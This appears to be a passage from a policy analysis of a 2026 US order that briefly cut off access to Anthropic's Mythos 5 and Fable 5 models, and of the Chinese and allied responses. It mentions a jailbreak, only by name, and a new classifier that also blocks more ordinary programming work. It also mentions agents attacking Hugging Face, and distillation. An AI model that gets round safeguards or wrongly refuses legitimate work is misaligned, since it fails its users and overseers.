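The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved users. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 companies and some government agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as also exempting the foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved users. Glasswing's international partners had to wait for access.

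On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations at first.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. However, the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming and debugging more often.

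Spencer Fane calls the settlement a ceasefire. Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but it did not say what would count as a breach. The letter offers no hearing or appeal, and it does not indicate what would lead the government to withdraw other developers' models.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company of an export licence requirement. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had not previously used one to control access to an AI model.

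Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by people and organisations from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That is a strange basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but it still requires an export.

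When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS gave an opinion in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and concluded in 2011 that a cloud company needed no deemed-export licences for foreign technical staff with access to customers' controlled data. Cloud companies are an imperfect comparison for Anthropic, which provides its own technology as well as the computer it runs on.

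For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the deemed export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A typical release is giving a foreign engineer the blueprint of a controlled machine. But a person who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, code or design, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

The government could respond that a distiller can recover some of the technology by asking a model enough questions. The Harvard article compares the model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a model's answers a release.

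Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. But this would justify blocking only such answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

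Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some kinds of sanctions. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. As with rented chips, the attempt to pass the Remote Access Security Act suggests that existing law did not clearly cover remote use.

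### The earlier attempt to license weights

The January 2025 diffusion rule put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the Commerce Control List, so a company would have needed a licence to send them to many foreign destinations. According to the Japanese website Timewell, the threshold was roughly 10^26 operations of training compute.

An H100 chip has a maximum speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a developer training on 30,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months. With 750 chips, roughly the number the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent at one site without a licence, it would take more than ten years.

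The two controls differ in these ways:

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Transferring the weights | Any foreign use, as well as transfer |
| Which models | All closed models above a published threshold | Two named families of models |
| Ordinary foreign customers | Could keep using a model hosted in the United States | Lost access |
| Notice | Published in advance | About 90 minutes |
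| What became of it | The Trump administration never enforced it | Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

Export law is better suited to controlling model weights than model use, because weights are something a company can send abroad. Anyone who gets them has the whole model and can keep it permanently. But the leading American developers have little reason to give their weights to a Chinese company, so a licence requirement mainly affects where they can run their own models. It does not stop spies from stealing the weights.

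Rozenshtein points out that a strict control on weights would also affect employees who handle them but are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers a company needs to fix its security problems. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes risk-based checks on individuals so that companies can keep recruiting abroad while protecting their secrets.

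Holland & Knight notes that BIS formally removed the export control on model weights in November 2026, but the agency's new rule does not establish that a model on an American server answering a foreigner's question is an export.

### The effect on the American lead

The June order was in force too briefly to change the US lead much. Even if it had stopped all distillation of Fable 5 and Chinese developers had no substitute, they would have lost 18 days. But they could still distil Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. The order probably had even less effect on misuse, because most attackers rely on cheaper models.

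Defenders lost 18 days as well. In the earlier example of a seven-month lead and four-month repairs, losing 18 days lowers the share of systems they repair in time from 83 to 80 per cent. The true loss was probably smaller, because companies could still install patches for flaws they had already found. The privacy association IAPP quotes the open letter's signatories as saying that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

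A permanent licence requirement would matter more, and its effect on the lead would depend mainly on how much copying it prevented and how much revenue American developers lost. If they lost 30 per cent of their revenue and cut their compute by the same share, their models would arrive about 1.7 months later, assuming effective compute grows 13-fold a year (12 × ln(1/0.7) / ln 13). The highest estimate of China's gain from distillation is 6.5 months, so the requirement would have to eliminate about a quarter of that gain to offset the delay. If the gain is half as large, the requirement would have to eliminate about half of it.

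The 30 per cent is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why a licence for use is a poor way to stop copying. Distillers already use false identities, and they could pose as Americans when opening accounts. A developer would need good identity checks to enforce the licence, and those checks would let it remove most distillers without turning away honest customers in Paris or Tokyo. Anthropic also claims to have cut distillation by 90 to 99 per cent since then by other means. If that is even roughly true, a licence could prevent little more.

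If a model required a licence, its developer would lose more than direct sales. Many businesses build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. National Law Review explains that a business using a controlled model might have to find every tool that could pass a foreign employee's request to it, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Some customers would avoid this work by choosing a model that Washington is less likely to restrict.

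The order also alarmed people in friendly countries, who saw that Washington could cut them off in an evening. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026), written in India two days later, described it as the worst fear of people who follow technology policy. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies and sees it as a security problem that the government may have handled badly. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that depends on an American model has to plan for interruptions, whatever the cause.

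A closed model's developer can control access to it through the servers it runs on. Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, but it could not cut off only the people the government was worried about. Some critics conclude that controls of this kind cannot work, which goes too far for closed models. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, where inspectors can count goods and check serial numbers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

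### Steps short of a shutdown

The government had milder options in June, and it used several of them to end the crisis. It could have first asked Anthropic to block the particular technique. If that failed, it could have limited the dangerous abilities to verified users, then restricted the whole model to approved organisations, and withdrawn the model only as a last resort. Officials say they did ask Anthropic to act first, so it matters how long they gave the company and what evidence they showed it.

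A choice between these steps requires a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score four things:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
4. how easily others can find or learn the technique.

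By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first two. The scheme's main weakness is this reliance on companies to grade flaws in their own products. The scores would be more credible if CAISI assigned them.

The Atlantic Council proposes a similar process. CAISI would review the model, and BIS could restrict it only after a written finding from CAISI. Commerce would publish what triggers a review, how serious a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. For an emergency suspension, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

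The expiry date would have made no difference in June, when the order lasted only 18 days, but requiring a written finding might have prevented the order. The standard of "ongoing harm" looks too strict, however. If testers found that a model on general sale would help anyone attack a power grid, the government should not have to wait for an attack. A standard of likely and serious harm, with the same reporting and expiry rules, would let the government act before the harm occurred.

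The Atlantic Council also warns against punishing disclosure. If a company's report to CAISI can lead to a shutdown, companies may stop reporting. Their partners may stop too. Amazon's researchers did what a security programme is meant to encourage, and this set off a worldwide suspension.

Rasser wants Congress to create a separate agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own legal powers for emergencies. The agency would treat every developer alike and have safeguards against capture, which means control by the industry it supervises. In response to the objection that such an agency would be captured, Rasser points out that unverified claims by private companies decided the outcome in June. Expanding CAISI would be quicker than building a new agency, because CAISI already has testers and agreements with the developers.

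De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, shows how officials could publish a threshold without revealing secret tests. Export rules for encryption have long stated the key length that requires a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could likewise publish the cyber abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

Two bills in Congress would do part of this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after a report of a serious incident. Like the chip bills, both will lapse in January unless they become law before then.

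The administration has not published a rule on when it may restrict a model. Its August framework for early access is secret, and the November rule covers chips. Commerce could therefore send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received, on equally short notice. Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to recognise one another's security reviews. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, AISI had examined Fable 5 before its release. British customers still lost access to it on the same evening as everyone else.

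## How China and other states respond

China is replacing American chips where it can, using AI across its economy and giving good models away abroad. In 2026 its government began to restrict what its AI companies may transfer to foreigners. Most other countries depend on the United States, China or both. The June order strengthened the case for national models and data centres, which many governments had already started to fund.

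### Chinese chips for Chinese models

Chan (2026) traces China's effort to build its own chip industry to the 1990s. He or she says American measures made it urgent, beginning with the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent, and Huawei made about half of those sales. American export controls explain part of the shift, because Nvidia could not sell its best products in China. The 41 per cent excludes the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

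Switching from Nvidia to another supplier takes work because most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. Huawei made its new Ascend 950PR more compatible with CUDA, and Chan reports that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of them in 2026. Each is about half as fast as an H100 at the 8-bit calculations common in AI. A year's output would equal about 375,000 H100s, or 8 per cent of the compute that the Institute for Progress expected China to have at the end of 2026.

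DeepSeek's experience shows that Chinese chips help more with inference than with training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. In April 2026 it released V4, which it had adapted to run on Huawei chips. Inference is easier to move to new hardware because a small group of chips can run a copy of a finished model. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

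Even so, chips that are only good for inference can help a developer train better models. For example, a company that uses half its Nvidia chips to serve customers would have twice as many for training and experiments if it moved all of that work to Huawei chips. At the 13-fold annual growth in effective compute assumed earlier, this would shorten its lag by 3.2 months. China does not have enough Huawei chips for every developer to do this, so the gain for the whole country is smaller.

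Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and the government later told companies to hold off buying the H200. By the earlier estimate, 500,000 H200s would have shortened the American lead by about half a month, so China loses little by forgoing them if this gives Chinese chipmakers reliable customers. Chan does not expect individual Chinese chips to match Nvidia's best in the foreseeable future. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty.

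### AI Plus

China's main programme for AI adoption is AI Plus. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published guidelines for it in August 2025. They set a target "penetration rate" for AI agents and devices with built-in AI of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Penetration is a loose measure, since a phone would presumably count even if its owner never used its AI assistant.

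Chan says the programme covers manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services. Robots are a particular priority. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Chan thinks American companies have some of the best robotics models but may struggle to match China's production.

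China's AI Plus initiative aims to get more value from models that are some months old. It does not shorten the lag between Chinese and American models, and could even lengthen it, because a chip running a factory's software is not available for training. If the initiative works, China will lose less by being behind, except in uses such as cyber operations where the newest model matters most.

### Free models and foreign users

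Chinese open-weight models have a large following abroad. By spring 2026, developers had published more than 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama, according to Fudan University. DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro was $3.48 per million tokens of output, according to the article, well below what leading American companies charged for similar models. Chan adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services in emerging markets, where they can supply the computers as well as the models.

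This competition affects the American lead mainly through revenue. If cheap Chinese models took 10 per cent of American developers' income and the developers cut their compute by the same share, their models would arrive about half a month later (12 × ln(1/0.9) / ln 13). The political effect is probably larger. An American order to cut off foreign users would have little effect on a foreign company that runs Qwen on its own machines, and Beijing cannot withdraw the model either.

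Giving models away also has drawbacks for China, because developers earn less from them and foreign competitors can study them. Some Chinese companies are becoming more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, a November Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson, says that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights.

### Beijing restricts its own companies

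Beijing now treats AI companies as strategic assets, as it showed most clearly with Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The founders had moved the company from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026). Officials also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law.

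According to the same report, the commerce ministry then met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Officials discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said China needs its own Mythos.

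On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, and Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describe the main provisions:

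| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; high-performance agents used in such systems; models offered as a service after training on the most sensitive national data |
| Licence | Weights and source code of the most advanced models; some AI tools for finding software flaws; designs for advanced AI chips |
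| No control | Use of a model through an app, website or online service; technology that is already public |

China's draft rules would require a developer to get a licence to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The thresholds are 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking. The compute threshold is the same as in the abandoned American diffusion rule. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. Developers could design models to stay just under that limit. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, because the draft does not name a ranking and counts safety,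 efficiency and popularity as well as ability.

The draft would regulate open models without banning them. The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development and for data centres that Chinese companies run abroad (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026)). This suggests that officials want to know about each release and be able to stop it, but do not plan to stop most. The consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine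 And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. These reductions will make the American lead in cyber skills harder to measure. If Moonshot keeps a more capable version of Kimi K3.1 Pro for itself or for the state, a test of the public version will make China look further behind than it is.

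*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the Communist Party loosens its hold on technology when it feels behind and needs growth, and tightens it when it feels strong. The October draft partly fits this pattern, since it followed a summer in which Chinese models seemed to have nearly caught up. But the reported fear of Mythos suggests that the government also worries that a rival's models are better, even if it considers its own worth guarding.

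### How China describes American policy

Chinese scholars and officials say American controls protect companies more than national security. The Fudan article calls the American approach "pan-securitization", by which it means treating ordinary commercial and technical questions as security threats. In its account, American developers have spent billions of dollars on training runs and want their government to protect that investment from cheaper competitors. It says AI should not be subject to "unilaterally defined 'security red lines'" or become the private property of a few leaders. It presents Chinese open models as the alternative and says they help poorer countries that want their own AI systems.

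The article predicts that American measures against distillation will raise Chinese developers' costs for a while and leave them short of good synthetic data. In the longer run, it expects the measures to push Chinese companies to innovate and lead to a world with several centres of AI. The short-term prediction concedes something to the American side, because if losing access to American models would leave Chinese developers short of data, distillation must be worth more to them than the rest of the article implies.

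China's commerce ministry said its draft export controls were not aimed at any country. A spokesperson said that terrorists or criminals could use some of the technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that "necessary management" would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts call the revision timely and routine for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it.

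American officials give much the same reasons for controlling models. China can fairly point out that it held a month of public consultation on its draft, while Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice of the June order. But once China accepts that a model can be dangerous enough to need an export licence, it cannot as easily dismiss every American control as protectionism.

### Why allies worry about dependence

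The June order treated America's closest allies like its rivals, and allied organisations had to wait longer than American ones to get Mythos 5 back. A British bank or a French hospital that relied on the model to find flaws in its software could do nothing to regain access sooner. Jacob Helberg, an American official, defended the episode in July, saying the brief curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026)).

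Helberg is the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Japan and Britain joined when it began in December 2025, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. Membership may help a country get chips and investment, but it did not protect these countries from the June order.

Governments had begun to pay for national computing power and models well before June:

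| | Main efforts | What they still need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia processors; a fund for domestic AI companies | Chips and frontier models |
| European Union | Plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each; Mistral's models | Chips, and models as good as the American ones |
| Japan | Subsidies for domestic models; Rapidus, a state-backed company that aims to make very advanced chips from 2027 | Nvidia's designs and frontier models |
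| India | More than 38,000 processors that start-ups and researchers can use at subsidised prices; models from the start-up Sarvam | Chips and frontier models |
| Gulf states | A planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi; the Emirates' Falcon models | Chips, export licences and frontier models |

Britain's machine, though large for a university, is small for an AI company. If each of its processors ran at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, the machine would take about 18 months to carry out 10^26 operations, the amount that both Washington and Beijing have used to define the most powerful models. A European gigafactory could do it in about a month. That is enough compute for a serious attempt at a frontier model, but a European developer would also need the researchers, the data and the money for experiments. Mistral has some of each, and ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.

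These projects all still depend on American chips, but a cut-off of chips would take effect more slowly than a cut-off of models. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, the ones already installed would keep running for years. Owning a data centre therefore protects a country from a sudden interruption, as long as it also has a model to run there.

An open-weight model is a reasonable reserve for that purpose. A government could keep a recent Chinese or European model on its own machines and switch to it if Washington withdrew a better one. Switching to a Chinese model would set the government back roughly six or seven months on general tasks. This would be tolerable for office work and most programming, but a security agency would lose much more because Chinese models are much weaker at writing exploits.

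China's draft rules make this reserve less dependable. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek or Qwen now can't be sure of future releases. They can keep the models they have already downloaded. But under the draft, the easiest way for foreigners to use a new Chinese model might be an online service run by a Chinese company. Beijing could switch off that service as easily as Washington switched off Fable 5.

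The Gulf states have tied themselves most closely to the United States. G42, the Emirates' main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would have about a fifth as much capacity as all of China's data centres have now. The Gulf states gain a great deal of compute from these arrangements, but they need continued American approval to fill their data centres with chips and renew them.

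Some countries have bargaining power of their own. Chipmakers cannot produce the most advanced chips without Dutch lithography machines or, in practice, without Japanese materials. American developers and officials both use tests from Britain's AI Security Institute. These strengths give Washington a reason to consult an ally before cutting off its access, though they do not substitute for having a frontier model.

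### Exporting chips and models as a package

The United States has responded to Chinese open models by making it easier for other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of AI technology. Under the programme, a group of companies offers a foreign customer chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The aim is to get countries to build on American technology before Huawei or Alibaba can offer an alternative.

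*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes three open questions for American policy: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. Tight controls on access make it much harder to spread American AI abroad, because a foreign government choosing a supplier for ten years will remember the June order.

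The chip export rules cause similar trouble. Malaysia and Indonesia both want large data centres and are natural customers for an American package, but exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to either country. Packages must comply with these controls, so a consortium may spend months arranging finance for a data centre and then have to wait for permission to ship the chips.

The two policies can work together when the buyer accepts close supervision. Approved companies in the Emirates get chips on conditions that limit Chinese access, and the sales bring American companies revenue they can spend on more compute. This arrangement suits rich states that want very large numbers of chips, but smaller buyers may prefer a slightly weaker Chinese model without inspections.

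Washington's most attractive offer to nervous allies would be a strong American model whose weights they could keep. But if the weights were open, China would get them too. A developer could instead place a closed model in an allied country's data centre and promise by contract not to withdraw it. Since November no general American rule has required a licence for such a transfer of weights. The customer would still have to trust that the Commerce Department would not send another letter. Published limits on when the government may restrict a model, like those the Atlantic Council proposes, would therefore help American sales as well as American developers.

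### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the texts are otherwise nearly identical. The talks are to cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Neither government's sentence on the warning channel defines an incident.

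In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer without revealing how to build them. Tests of cyber skills are harder to share safely, because a good test of whether a model can attack a network also shows a developer what to train for.

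Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement.

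Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers far more but is much weaker until someone defines "major military actions". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides specify which decisions humans must make.

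Trump has also limited how far the talks can go. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That position rules out a treaty on the pace of development for now, but not warnings or shared tests.

The warning channel would be most useful for an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face. If an American developer's agents attacked a Chinese company in the same way, a quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel would help much less with suspected espionage, because it depends on each side admitting that a system is its own, which neither will readily do for an intelligence operation. In December, China denied the suspected break-ins at American agencies, and Trump shrugged them off.
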